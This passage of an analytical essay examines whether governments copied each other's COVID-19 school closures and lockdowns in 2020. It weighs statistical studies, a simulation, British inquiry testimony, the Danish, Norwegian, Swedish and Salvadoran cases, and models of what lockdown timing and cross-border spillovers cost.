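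Shen and Vega's main models can estimate the declaration's effect because each region's clock starts on a different date, when the region reaches ten cases. The estimate therefore depends on comparing, say, a European country with an East Asian one that had reached the same point on its clock weeks earlier. Anything alarming that happened in mid-March would create the same contrast. They report that the declaration remains significant when every country's clock starts on the same day, but this check is hard to interpret because an ordinary Cox model could not estimate the declaration's effect in that case. Their alternative models with smooth baselines can, but a smooth baseline cannot follow a sudden jump in the rate of lockdowns, so these models will attribute a jump in mid-March to whichever variable switches on at that time.

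Their other checks have a similar weakness. Shen and Vega used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, to rank the variables by how much each helped predict when schools closed. The declaration and the two counts of adopters ranked near the top. All three are closely correlated with the date, so we would also expect this ranking if the date itself, and the news that came with it, mattered most.

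The estimates for worldwide cases and deaths show the same difficulty. More deaths worldwide went with faster adoption, but more cases worldwide went with slower adoption. This may be a statistical artifact, because models often give opposite signs to variables that rise together, and worldwide cases, deaths and adoptions all rose together in March. Shen and Vega suggest another possible explanation, that governments were unconcerned by the early rise in cases in and around China and took notice only when people began dying elsewhere.

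The regional counts are the most informative part of the study because they differ between countries on the same date and so do not cancel out. They predicted school closures and both kinds of travel restriction, even with the worldwide count and the declaration in the same model. They did not predict workplace closures or restrictions on public events, although adoption density had predicted both in the OECD study, which had no worldwide count alongside the regional one. The samples differ, but shared timing may explain some of the OECD result for those two measures. Regional alarm could still explain part of the remaining association, since the models control for a country's own cases but not for daily news from neighboring countries.

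On this evidence, neighbours' decisions probably affected which governments closed schools or restricted travel a little sooner than others. It is still unknown how much of the worldwide rush came from alarm and how much from imitation, because both would have made such measures more likely in every country on the same days.

### A simulation in which governments only imitate

Oswald and colleagues assumed that governments imitate similar governments, then simulated 164 countries to check whether this would produce a wave of lockdowns like that of March 2020. They used an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate decision-makers follow simple rules.

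The central idea is an adoption threshold, which is how many similar governments must have acted, or how similar they must be, before a given government acts too. This model fixes the number at 18 and lets the similarity vary. The distance between two countries is the average of their differences in income per head, democracy and the location of their capitals, each scaled from 0 to 1. Britain's distance is 0.04 from Germany, 0.31 from Argentina and 0.5 from Somalia. Each day, for every country without a lockdown, the model averages the distances to the 18 locked-down countries closest to it. If that average is below the government's threshold, it locks down.

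Suppose a government's threshold is 0.13, the model's general setting before adjustment for democracy. Of the 18 nearest countries in lockdown, nine are at a distance of 0.05 and nine at 0.25. The average is 0.15, which is above the threshold, so the government waits. If two more countries at a distance of 0.05 lock down and replace two of the distant ones, the average falls to about 0.128 and the government acts. Its own epidemic does not affect the decision. Individual thresholds run from 0.02 to 0.25 and are higher in more democratic countries, so those countries act even when the countries in lockdown are less similar to them.

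In the simulation, a government can also lock down on its own initiative. The daily chance of this is about 1% for most countries, higher where the population is dense and lower where democracy is strong. Without these independent decisions, too few countries would be in lockdown to prompt the others to follow. The simulation starts with the 8% of countries, including China and Italy, that were already in lockdown on 1 March.

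The simulated share of countries in lockdown, averaged over 100 runs, closely follows the real share, with a correlation above 0.99. The largest gap, around 16 March, is about ten percentage points. But individual runs vary widely, and the model is much worse at identifying which countries were in lockdown. In mid-March it gets only about half of them right.

Getting half the countries right is a poor result when about half the world's countries are in lockdown, because tossing a coin for each one, or guessing that none had locked down, would do about as well. Part of the error comes from runs in which the whole wave arrives too early or too late, but even the better runs are right for only about 60% of countries between 10 and 20 March.

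Oswald and colleagues then used a particle filter to correct the simulation as it ran. Every five days they compared 1,000 runs with the real data, dropped the worst fits and copied the best. This cut the squared error in the worldwide total by between 10% and 40% during the critical ten days, and by nearly 75% at best later in the month. It hardly improved predictions of which countries were in lockdown, even when they made the correction daily. They attribute this to the model rather than the filter, because the filter can only choose among runs and none of the runs had the right countries in lockdown.

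The simulation lends little support to the claim that similarities in income, democracy and location determined which governments followed which. If they had, a model built on them should have recovered more of the order in which governments acted. Governments may have watched different peers from the ones the model assumes, since it leaves out language, trade and the foreign news that voters follow. The order may also have depended mainly on domestic matters, or on chance.

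### What a good fit proves

The model's close match to the worldwide curve is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.99 would normally be, because Oswald and colleagues adjusted the model's settings until its average curve resembled the real one. The match is therefore not an independent test. They also chose a peer group of 18 because it gave the most plausible shape, so that figure does not measure how many countries governments really watch.

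A model without imitation can produce a similar rise. In one such model, 8% of countries are in lockdown on 1 March, as in the simulation. Each of the others has a 1% chance of locking down per day for ten days and then, after an alarm, a 20% chance per day for the next ten. The share in lockdown is about 17% on 11 March and 91% on 21 March. This curve climbs fastest on the first day of the alarm, while the actual rise built up over several days, but letting the alarm grow day by day would make the model's rise more gradual. We cannot tell which model is right from the worldwide total alone.

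The simulation shows that a handful of early lockdowns could have spread around the world within a month through governments imitating similar governments, even if none of them looked at case counts. The speed of the wave therefore does not prove that it had a common external cause. The simulation does not show that imitation was necessary or that it happened. Nor does it independently confirm the OECD study, because Oswald and colleagues took the roles of democracy and population density from that study's results. They acknowledge that the model cannot explain the lockdowns already in place on 1 March and that it leaves out the WHO's advice, which they think very probably influenced governments too.

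Some runs produce no wave by 20 March. In these runs, too few countries happen to lock down on their own initiative, so most governments never see enough similar countries in lockdown to follow them, and the share of countries in lockdown stays low well after the actual share had surged. Early movers matter far less if a common alarm is responsible, because each government is responding to the news and the wave arrives even if the first few governments hold back. The two explanations therefore differ on whether the world would still have locked down in March if Italy and the few governments that acted soon after it had waited another fortnight.

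## What decision makers said and did

We can't observe what governments would have done without Italy's lockdown in March 2020, but ministers and advisers have since explained, some of them under oath, how much other countries influenced their decisions. These accounts may overstate or understate that influence. A government that has already decided to close its schools may mention its neighbours' closures only to make the decision easier to defend, while a witness at an inquiry may prefer to say that the data were decisive than to admit to copying. Most of these accounts also came months or years later, so documents written at the time deserve more weight.

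### Britain's change of course

The British government at first tried to mitigate the epidemic, slowing it enough to lower the peak without trying to stop it. Its pandemic plan, written for influenza, said that schools should generally stay open unless a pandemic had a very high impact. The government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) began to consider school closures on 4 February. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that SAGE did not recommend them sooner because a closure intended to lower the peak could wait. To delay the wave, he said, schools would have had to close before almost anything else, which would have harmed children greatly. Until 15 March, Whitty advised that schools might well stay open until the Easter holidays.

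On 16 March, Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London published projections that the virus could kill over half a million people in Britain and over 2 million in the United States without countermeasures. Mitigation would roughly halve those figures, to 250,000 and up to 1.2 million. They concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which means driving infections down instead of only slowing their growth. According to *Neil Ferguson*, a New Statesman profile (Cowley, 2020), Ferguson believes that the figure of 250,000 changed British policy. It implied that even with every measure short of a lockdown, hospitals would have more patients than they could treat.

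Ferguson tried to get the prime minister's attention on 10 March by emailing a paper about when to trigger such measures to Ben Warner, an adviser at Number 10, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) heard. The government announced restrictions short of a lockdown on 16 March, school closures for most pupils on 18 March and a lockdown on 23 March.

Whitty attributes the decision on schools to two changes between 16 and 18 March. New data showed that the epidemic was further along and growing faster than SAGE had thought, and modellers became more confident that closing schools would help. SAGE estimated on 17 March that closures would cut the reproduction number (R), the average number of people each infected person infects, by 10% to 20%. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

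A cut of that size could matter a great deal if other measures had already brought R close to 1. If they had reduced it to 1.1, a thousand new infections would lead to about 1,600 in the fifth round of transmission. If closing schools cut R by a further 15%, to 0.935, there would be about 710. SAGE could therefore describe closure as one of the less effective single measures and still conclude that it might be necessary. Its members also did not think they could wait to see whether the restrictions of 16 March were enough, because a school closure takes at least three weeks to affect hospital admissions.

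SAGE's written advice supports Whitty's account. On 16 March it said schools might have to close to keep demand for critical care within the health service's capacity. Whitty was also unlikely to have favoured closure just because it was popular elsewhere. AP reported that in earlier testimony he said he had been warier than others of the harm that school closures and lockdowns would do.

The British decision shows a weakness in the statistical studies. Their models use recorded cases and deaths, but SAGE was reacting to its estimate of unrecorded infections and to a projection of how many intensive-care beds patients would need. A government can therefore respond to its own epidemic even if its official case count does not predict when it acts. Britain would look like a follower in a hazard model because Ireland, Norway and Denmark had already closed their schools.

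Whitty mentioned other countries' school closures in his testimony, but not as the reason for Britain's. He cited Ireland, Italy and China as evidence that ministers must have known closure was possible. He also said SAGE looked at Singapore, which had introduced social distancing in schools, for ways to keep British schools open longer. When counsel asked whether any country had found an alternative that worked, Whitty replied that more than 100 countries had closed their schools and that Sweden was possibly the only comparable exception. His answer is a reasonable defence of the decision five years later, but it doesn't show that the other closures influenced it.

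There is more direct evidence that other countries' decisions encouraged Britain to wait. Pym's BBC report, *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, quotes the inquiry's conclusion that Whitty "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment". Containment meant finding and isolating cases before the virus could spread widely. It had failed by 12 March, although SAGE did not yet know how far the virus had spread. Whitty thought it best to wait for the WHO. He may have trusted its judgement, but the theory of reputational herding also predicts reluctance to move first when few others have acted. The inquiry later judged that Britain's delay was harmful.

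### How Italy's example mattered

British officials had a plan that at least mentioned school closures. They had no plan for a lockdown, according to Hallett, the inquiry's chair, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement presenting the inquiry's second report. Saam and colleagues argued that governments following their own plans could have closed schools at the same time without copying one another, but that explanation does not work for Britain's lockdown, which was not in its plan.

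British advisers got the idea of a lockdown from abroad, as Ferguson described in a December 2020 interview with The Times, quoted in UnHerd (2020). SAGE's members had watched China confine whole communities and assumed that only a one-party state could do it. "We couldn't get away with it in Europe, we thought," Ferguson said, but then Italy did it and the advisers realised they could.

In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 17 October 2023* (2023), Ferguson says that he was more sceptical than some that China's measures would succeed and that data from China changed his mind. So he learned from China that a lockdown could reduce infections, and from Italy that a European democracy could impose one. He could draw the conclusion from Italy before anyone knew whether its lockdown was working.

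Ferguson's remark is unusually direct evidence that one government's decision changed what another government's advisers thought possible. But he was an adviser, not a minister, and he told Cowley that he had never spoken to the prime minister. He was also talking about lockdowns, not school closures, and speaking after lockdowns had become familiar. Britain did not announce its lockdown until thirteen days after Italy's national lockdown began, and for the first five of those days Whitty still thought that schools might stay open until Easter. Italy's example may have made lockdown an option for Britain without persuading anyone there to choose it.

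Italy also provided evidence of danger. Cowley reports that Ferguson's team refined its model to account for the collapse of local health systems in Lombardy. This influence did not depend on Italy's lockdown, because without it Lombardy's hospitals would have been at least as full and the British projections at least as frightening. Governments that acted on this evidence were responding to a shared danger, even though the evidence came from a country that had locked down.

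In early March, Ferguson showed the same projections to Simon Cauchemez, a colleague at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, who showed them to President Macron. Ferguson understood, apparently only second-hand, that they were one of three pieces of evidence that persuaded Macron to lock down France. France closed its schools on 16 March, two days before Britain announced that it would do the same. In a worldwide count of adopters, the French closure would appear as a possible influence on the British one, but both governments had seen work by the same modellers.

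The evidence that Italy's decision put political pressure on British ministers is weaker. Once Italy had locked down, journalists and opposition politicians could ask why Britain had not. Macron described the British approach as "benign neglect", but it is unclear whether his criticism affected anyone in London. SAGE's minutes don't mention such pressure, but that is little evidence against it, because they record scientific advice and not what ministers feared.

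### Who decided in Denmark and Norway

Denmark, Norway and Sweden have similar incomes and health systems, and all three had relatively few infections in mid-March. *Fetal death after the introduction of COVID-19 mitigation measures* (Magnus, Oakley and colleagues, 2022), a study of pregnancies in the three countries, compares when each introduced its restrictions. The table combines the study's dates with the dates of government announcements and reopenings.

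| | Denmark | Norway | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of closures | 11 March | 12 March | None for primary schools |
| Upper secondary schools and universities | Closed 13 March | Closed 12 March | Recommended to close 17 March |
| Day care and primary schools | Closed 16 March | Closed 12 March | Stayed open |
| Primary schools begin to reopen | 15 April | 27 April | Not applicable |

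The Danish government announced its closures first, but Norway's primary schools closed first. Johansen, Astrup and colleagues (2020), in *Infection prevention guidelines and considerations for paediatric risk groups*, date the Norwegian closure to 13 March, three days before Denmark's. A study that dates adoption to the day a measure takes effect would record Norway as the leader and Denmark as the possible follower, although any influence more likely ran from Denmark to Norway.

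Denmark's prime minister took charge on 27 February, the day the country confirmed its first case. Until then, the health authorities had handled the virus as a routine matter and advised that it was unlikely to spread to Denmark. The Danish Parliament's *Managing the Covid-19-Crisis* (2021), the summary of an inquiry by five professors, says that events in Italy in late February and early March had caused particular concern. On 11 March the prime minister announced that schools and day care would close and that public employees in non-critical jobs would stay at home.

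The Danish Health Authority, which would normally lead in a health crisis, did not drive this decision. It relied on its experience of influenza and was reluctant to give the answers the government wanted. The government asked for health advice but insisted that politicians would decide, and a new law then reduced the agency to an advisory role. In its summary, the inquiry does not specify what the agency advised about schools, but it criticises the authorities for giving parliament and the public the impression that the measures strictly followed health advice. A researcher who relied on the government's public explanations would therefore have overestimated the influence of its health experts.

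The inquiry found "conspicuous similarities" in the content and timing of the Danish, Norwegian and German responses, while Sweden's was very different. The professors concluded that political institutions could not explain this pattern, because Denmark, Norway and Germany are governed differently and still made similar choices. They attributed it to "political choice".

That conclusion does not explain why three governments made the same choice in the same week. They might have copied one another or reacted in the same way to the news from Italy. The professors had access to government documents but were not allowed to interview the ministers and civil servants involved.

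Two health agencies in Norway disagreed about closing day care and primary schools. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health, which had most of the expertise on infectious disease, strongly opposed closure. Its experts thought that children played only a marginal part in spreading the virus and that closure would harm vulnerable children most. The Norwegian Directorate of Health, which is closer to the government and had authority over the institute in a pandemic, favoured closure.

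*Scientization Under Pressure* (Christensen and Lægreid, 2022) describes how the directorate prevailed. At a meeting on 10 March, the institute warned against restricting contact too early. That day, the health minister briefed parliament without mentioning that the country might close down within days. Officials made the decision on 12 March at a meeting the institute did not attend, and the institute then had fifteen minutes to assess the directorate's proposals. The ministry had given the directorate the power to act, so one agency overruled another with the government's support.

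The timing fits with Norway copying Denmark, which had announced its closures the day before. But Italy's lockdown had begun on 10 March, the WHO had described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, and Johansen and colleagues report that cases in Norway were rising rapidly, with signs of community spread. Any of these could have changed officials' minds between 10 and 12 March.

Norway's health minister, Bent Høie, later told a government-appointed commission that it was better to be criticised for doing too much than too little. This is evidence of concern about blame, but that concern could have led Norway to close its schools even if Denmark had kept its own open. Prime minister Erna Solberg said that the government had no long-term strategy until the end of March. She told the commission, in an interview quoted in The Local's *Was Norway ill prepared for the Covid 19 pandemic* (2021),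 that before then the government simply had to do everything it could to get infections down.

Christensen and Lægreid, who used the commission's report and interview transcripts, found little sign that Norway's regulations drew on lessons from other countries. But a country can imitate others without learning from them, and they suspect Norway did so with face masks. The institute doubted for months that masks did much good, but the government recommended them later in 2020, "probably mainly because the measure had been widely adopted in other countries". This is their interpretation, not an admission by the government. Imitation is more plausible for masks than for schools because the mask decision came months after the first alarm, when infections were rising again but the danger was already well known.

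Norway also adopted a restriction that very few other countries had. For five weeks that spring, including Easter, it banned people from staying at their holiday cottages, to prevent them from overwhelming small rural health services. Local mayors had asked for the ban, and the institute opposed it. Norwegian ministers were therefore responding at least partly to pressure at home, rather than only copying their neighbours.

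Norwegian officials looked abroad when they reopened schools. Johansen and colleagues, who helped to write the guidelines for primary schools, reviewed advice from Denmark, Britain, Canada and the United States. They found it useful but thought it did not explain how to keep young children apart while still caring for them, so they recommended fixed groups of up to 15 pupils for the youngest classes. Denmark had begun to reopen its primary schools twelve days before Norway. That was too recent to show whether reopening was safe, but it gave Norwegian officials practical guidance. A model that records only the dates on which governments relax their measures would not capture this kind of borrowing.

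### Why Sweden did not follow

Swedish ministers left most decisions to the Public Health Agency and its state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell. The agency recommended remote teaching for older students but did not call for primary schools to close, and the government followed its advice. Fooladi (2020), in *Between Education and Opinion-Making*, points out that this made Sweden's response closer to expert advice than Norway's, even though people abroad often saw Sweden as the country taking a gamble. Specialists at the Norwegian institute had also wanted to keep primary schools open, but the Norwegian government preferred the advice of the directorate.

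Sweden's constitution explains some of this, because it gives public agencies more independence from ministers than they have in most countries. Fooladi also cites two law professors who argued that a general lockdown would violate the freedom of movement that the constitution guarantees even in a peacetime emergency. That may explain why Swedes did not have to stay at home, but it does not explain well why primary schools stayed open, since closing a school does not stop anyone from travelling.

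An independent agency may also have made Swedish ministers less vulnerable to blame. A minister who keeps schools open while every neighbour closes them can cite the agency's advice in defence if deaths rise. Danish and Norwegian ministers had taken more of the responsibility themselves, so they had more to gain from doing what other governments did. Nobody has tested this idea, but it would explain why three governments that had heard the same news made different decisions.

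Sweden's case is compatible with the statistical claim that governments imitated one another, which is only that neighbours' closures made a closure more likely. Suppose a government had a 2% chance of closing its schools on a given day when none of its neighbours had done so. With the ratio of 1.32 that Sebhatu and colleagues estimated, eight closures in its region would raise that chance to about 18% a day. The government would still have a 6% chance of keeping its schools open for another two weeks. If all 36 OECD countries were in that position, we would expect about two to keep their schools open for that long, and three did keep their primary schools open.

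Sweden did not close its primary schools, which is stronger evidence against the idea that governments had no choice but to follow. It counts equally against the view that shared alarm made closure inevitable, because Swedes were also worried enough to change their behaviour. Magnus and colleagues note that from mid-March people in all three countries used public transport less, commuted less and spent more time at home, although the change was smaller in Sweden.

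Sweden took milder measures at about the same time as its neighbours, as we would expect if it had felt some of the same pressure or alarm. It banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 11 March, the day that Denmark restricted gatherings of more than 100, and it recommended remote teaching for older students within a week of the Danish and Norwegian closures. Studies that count only compulsory national closures treat Sweden as a country that never acted.

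### El Salvador's closure before its first case

Governments that closed schools before recording a case seem to provide some of the best evidence of imitation, since they had no known epidemic of their own to respond to. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele announced school closures and a ban on foreign visitors on 11 March 2020, a week before the country confirmed its first infection.

Bukele justified the decision by pointing to Italy, which he said had a stronger health system than El Salvador and would have wanted to take such measures earlier. By this reasoning, El Salvador was trying to avoid Italy's mistake, and was learning more from Italy's epidemic than from its lockdown. Having no domestic cases was part of the argument for closing, because waiting for cases would be too dangerous for a country with few intensive-care beds.

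Bukele's stated reason may not have been the whole explanation. Italy's national lockdown had begun only the day before, which made drastic measures look less extraordinary. Bukele was also in conflict with the legislature, whose chamber he had entered with armed soldiers a month earlier, and an emergency was likely to strengthen his position. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies when they stood to gain more power from them. But his stated reason does not depend on imitating another country, and other governments without a recorded case could have reasoned the same way.

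## Whether following other governments was a mistake

A government's reasons for locking down don't settle whether the decision was right, since it could copy its neighbour and choose well or study its own data carefully and still choose badly. British officials relied heavily on their own scientists in March 2020, and a public inquiry later concluded that they had locked down too late. They would have acted sooner if they had copied Italy. A fair assessment of copying compares it with what governments would otherwise have done, which for many was to wait for more evidence at home.

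### What copying can cost

A government that closes its schools on the same date as its neighbour may be at a very different point in its epidemic. If its outbreak is a month behind, the closure may come a month early, and children miss a month of lessons for little benefit. The loss can grow later because governments were less inclined to follow their neighbours in relaxing restrictions than in tightening them. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett said that lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives but also "brought ordinary childhood to a halt". She found that none of the UK's four governments had adequately considered how closing schools would affect children. A government that copies others quickly has even less time to plan for such harm.

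Poorer countries probably ran the greatest risk of closing too early. Summan and Nandi (2021), in *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, measured how long governments waited after their first case before closing schools, banning travel or locking down. The average was about 9 days in low-income countries and 22 in high-income ones. It was 11 days in countries with relatively many children and 22 in the rest. Young populations were in less danger from the virus, so these countries gained less from each infection they prevented. Lockdowns also do particular harm where the state cannot support people who lose their income. But countries poorly prepared for epidemics also acted sooner, and they had good reason to.

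Copying also makes governments' mistakes more alike. In the cascade model, each government is less likely to err if it copies, but one time in five nearly all of them are wrong together. If a hundred governments each decided alone, about two-thirds would be right, and the others could learn from them.

Governments can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Murphy, Lim and colleagues explain in *Effectiveness of social distancing measures and lockdowns for reducing transmission of COVID-19* (2023) that many countries closed schools early because children play an important part in spreading influenza. If influenza was a poor guide to COVID-19, it would have misled even governments that made their decisions independently.

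When countries all do the same thing, researchers also learn less about which measures work. Suppose a country closes its schools and bans gatherings in the same week, and R falls from 2.8 to 0.7, a quarter of what it was. Each measure may have halved R, or closing schools may have cut it by only a tenth and the ban on gatherings may account for nearly all the rest. If every country takes both measures at once, researchers can't separate the two effects, however many countries they study. Murphy and colleagues reviewed 338 studies of nine kinds of social distancing and found no setting in which only one kind had been in force.

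More variety in policy would have helped everyone learn. But a government that kept its schools open would have taken the risk alone while the rest of the world shared the knowledge, which gave few governments a reason to volunteer.

### The danger of waiting for local evidence

Ferguson estimated that infections were doubling every three to four days before Britain's lockdown. If they double every 3.5 days, a one-week delay allows two doublings, or four times as many infections, and a two-week delay allows sixteen times as many.

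Hospital admissions lag well behind infections. *Shut and re-open* (Stage, Shingleton and colleagues, 2021) cites Danish estimates that people who needed hospital treatment were admitted 10 to 14 days after infection. At the same rate of doubling, new infections would grow between 7-fold and 16-fold in that time. A government that waits for its wards to start filling is therefore reacting to the epidemic as it was when new infections were a small fraction of their current number.

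Infections also fall more slowly than they rise. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* that R was 0.68 in the middle of England's first lockdown. If each round of infection takes about six days, infections take about three weeks at that rate to fall to a quarter of their starting level. A lockdown that starts one week late may therefore have to last three weeks longer to reach the same level. A country that is going to lock down anyway can lose fewer lives and less schooling by acting early.

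This reasoning holds only where the virus is already spreading, and in early March governments often could not tell whether it was. Ferguson told a Times Higher Education conference in November 2020 that Britain and several other European countries had spent too long testing a few hundred travellers from China and the rest of Asia, when people returning from European hotspots were the greater concern. A low case count could mean that there were few infections or that officials were testing the wrong people.

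A government whose country was at an earlier stage of the epidemic than Italy could learn more about its near future from Italy's epidemic than from its own case count. Suppose a country has one-sixteenth as many infections per head as Italy, and its infections double every 3.5 days. It is four doublings, or two weeks, behind Italy, so if Italian hospitals can't cope today, its own may not cope in two weeks. This forecast is less reliable for a country with a younger population, more hospital beds or less contact between people, so it was more reliable for France than for Botswana.

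But a government that reasons this way is responding to Italy's epidemic rather than its lockdown. The case for copying the lockdown itself is narrower. A government without the staff or data to make its own forecast may reasonably assume that better-informed neighbours have made one, but that assumption will be wrong if those neighbours were copying too.

### What a week's delay cost in England

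Knock and colleagues also fitted a model of transmission in England to data on deaths, hospital admissions, tests and antibodies, then reran it with different lockdown dates. The first wave killed an estimated 48,600 people by 1 July 2020. In the model, locking down one week earlier reduces deaths to 25,600 (95% interval 15,900 to 38,400), and locking down one week later raises them to 132,800 (91,900 to 180,700).

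*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on political decisions, accepted that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. Its executive summary said modelling had "established" that this would have reduced deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. The estimate is much less certain than "established" implies. If we take the total of 48,600 deaths as fixed, the interval runs from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths prevented.

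In February 2026 the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the summary for overstating the certainty of the result. Its letter to the inquiry, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, also points out that the 23,000 is the combined effect of moving both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Ferguson, a co-author of the study, had confirmed this, but the published study had not made it clear. The inquiry's secretary replied in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the word "established" was too definitive, but that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

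Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, had questioned an earlier version of the claim in June 2020, when Ferguson told parliament that locking down a week sooner would have at least halved the death toll. In a comment for the Science Media Centre (2020), Wood argued that this assumed infections had grown exponentially until the lockdown, whereas the dates of deaths and the usual time from infection to death were also consistent with fatal infections having begun to fall several days earlier. He added that the eventual toll should include deaths caused by the lockdown.

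If Wood is right, the milder measures of 16 March were already responsible for much of the fall in infections. Introducing them earlier would still have saved lives, so his objection casts more doubt on the effect of the compulsory lockdown than on the value of acting earlier. Hallett said that if the government had introduced the measures of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter and "conceivably" unnecessary. In that case, Britain might have done best to act as early as Italy without copying everything Italy did.

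A second model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, also moved both the voluntary and compulsory measures, but produced a larger estimate. In the model, acting a week earlier reduced confirmed cases by 74% by 1 June, prevented about 34,000 deaths, and cut the time England needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35. A 74% reduction is almost exactly what we would expect if infections doubled every 3.5 days. But the model relies on confirmed cases, which depended on how many people were tested as well as how many were infected.

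The benefit of locking down earlier also depends on how people are already behaving. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a modelling study of Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, found that starting lockdowns one or two weeks earlier would have reduced hospital admissions over the next 50 days in most cases. The result for starting the second lockdown a week earlier was inconclusive because people had already begun to reduce their contacts.

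None of these models counts lost schooling or other harms, and the English estimates stop at the start of summer. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, criticise the inquiry more broadly for accepting premises without question and giving too little thought to alternative explanations.

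Despite these doubts, the evidence favours earlier action in Britain, and copying its neighbours would have led to it. But Britain had a large, growing outbreak that its officials had underestimated. In the same models, locking down a week earlier would bring much less benefit to a country where the virus was hardly spreading.

### What closing schools achieved

We can't judge from estimates for a whole lockdown whether governments were right to copy school closures in particular. Stage and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of school closures by comparing Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the German states. They fitted a model to each epidemic up to five days after schools closed, because the closure would not affect the figures sooner. They then projected the model forward and looked for the day when the actual figures fell clearly below the projection.

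In six German states this happened six to eight days after schools closed, by which time the growth rate was 49% to 82% lower than projected. But Germany also shut non-essential businesses on 16 March, around the time that schools closed. The best evidence that closing schools had a separate effect comes from Baden-Württemberg, which closed its schools three days after most other states effectively had. Its slowdown came correspondingly later, which suggests that school closures caused at least part of it.

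The Nordic countries provide weaker evidence, although they seem to offer a natural experiment. Denmark had recorded about 800 cases when it closed its schools, and Norway about 1,100. Sweden had about 1,400 when it ended classroom teaching for students aged 16 and over, while its primary schools stayed open. Hospital admissions slowed in Denmark and Norway, but too soon for the school closures to have caused it, because admission follows infection by 10 to 14 days. Sweden had no sustained slowdown at the time when ending classes for older students should have produced one.

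Sweden had far more deaths per head in spring 2020 than Denmark and Norway, but we can't attribute the difference to Sweden keeping its primary schools open, because the other two countries had also closed many other places and restricted more of daily life.

Reopening is more informative, because governments did it in stages. Stage and colleagues found no significant rise in the growth of infections or hospital admissions when younger children returned in Denmark, Norway and Germany. They also found none when older pupils returned in Denmark and Norway. In Germany, where the virus was more widespread, infections rose among students, but not staff, after most students had gone back. These results suggest that closing primary schools did less to slow the spread than closing secondary schools. But the schools had reopened with smaller classes and widespread testing, so the results do not show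 that leaving schools open as normal in March would have been safe.

Comparing England's two lockdowns in 2020 suggests that closing schools had a larger effect. Schools closed to most pupils in the first lockdown and stayed open in the second. Knock and colleagues estimate that R was 0.68 midway through the first and 0.88 midway through the second. Without immunity from earlier infections, R in the second would have been about 1.05, just high enough for the epidemic to grow. But more workplaces also stayed open in the second lockdown, and a more transmissible variant had begun to spread.

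The wider literature is also divided. More than half of the 104 studies of school closures in Murphy and colleagues' review found strong evidence that the closures worked, but all 104 were observational. *The Impact of Policy Measures on Human Mobility, COVID-19 Cases, and Mortality* describes an American study by Courtemanche and colleagues that found no significant effect of closing schools, although it used data only from March and April 2020. Brauner and colleagues wrote in December 2020 that large-scale restrictions had worked in combination, but that the effects of individual measures were still largely unknown.

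Governments copied school closures from one another, and researchers still have trouble separating the benefit of closing schools from that of other measures. Closing them may still have been reasonable in March 2020, when ministers knew much less about how children spread the virus. But the uncertain benefit weakens the case for keeping primary schools closed once infections had fallen and evidence from Denmark had begun to arrive.

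### Why spillovers favour coordination, not imitation

One country's decision can affect others, because people carry infections across borders and take cues from people elsewhere. The argument so far has left out these effects. Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, measured them between American states, using the movements of 27 million mobile devices, the dates of stay-at-home orders and data on friendships among 220 million Facebook users. Movement in a state fell as much when a third of the states with close geographic or social ties to it issued stay-at-home orders as when it issued its own.

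A follow-up study, *Interdependent program evaluation* (Zhao, Holtz and Aral, 2021), found that a state's own closure reduced movement by 3% to 4%, while closures in all the other states reduced it by a further 8% to 14%. Closures could also push people elsewhere, since travel from locked-down places to open ones rose by 12% to 29%. The models control for local cases, deaths, unemployment and weather. But states linked by many friendships also tend to share news, so shared alarm may explain some of the apparent influence of other states' closures.

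When the effects of a lockdown spill over to neighbours, each government has too little reason to act. Suppose closing does a state 10 units of harm but prevents 8 units at home and 4 next door. If two such neighbours each count only the benefit at home, neither will close, even though closing together would prevent 12 units of harm in each state and cause only 10. Holtz and colleagues call the welfare lost by deciding separately the "loss from anarchy". In their model, it grows with the number of states that refuse to cooperate and the size of the spillovers. In *The cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, an article for MIT's business school, Brown reports that total welfare could be up to 69% lower without coordination. That figure comes from a simple theoretical model that uses the measured spillovers, so it is less secure than the measurements.

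Countries affect one another in the same way. *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* estimates that weaker control of the virus in Northern Ireland led to between 7,186 and 9,611 cases in the Republic's five border counties during the first year, or 26% to 35% of all their cases. *From Diversity to Coordination*, a legal and economic analysis of Europe's response, gives the example of a Dutch resident who travels to Belgium, where the rules are stricter. Belgians then bear some of the risk of a Dutch policy they did not choose. The analysis also describes a benefit of different national policies, which is that countries can learn from one another and suit the rules to their own people's attitudes to risk.

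These findings support coordination, in which governments consider their effects on one another and agree on what each will do, but not imitation. In the two-state example, if both states start with their schools open and each copies the other, the schools stay open. Copying can spread inaction as easily as action, and Britain's reluctance to be the first country to abandon containment may have been an example. When copying spreads closures, it may reduce infections across borders, but only by luck, because no government has considered whether the timing suits the others.

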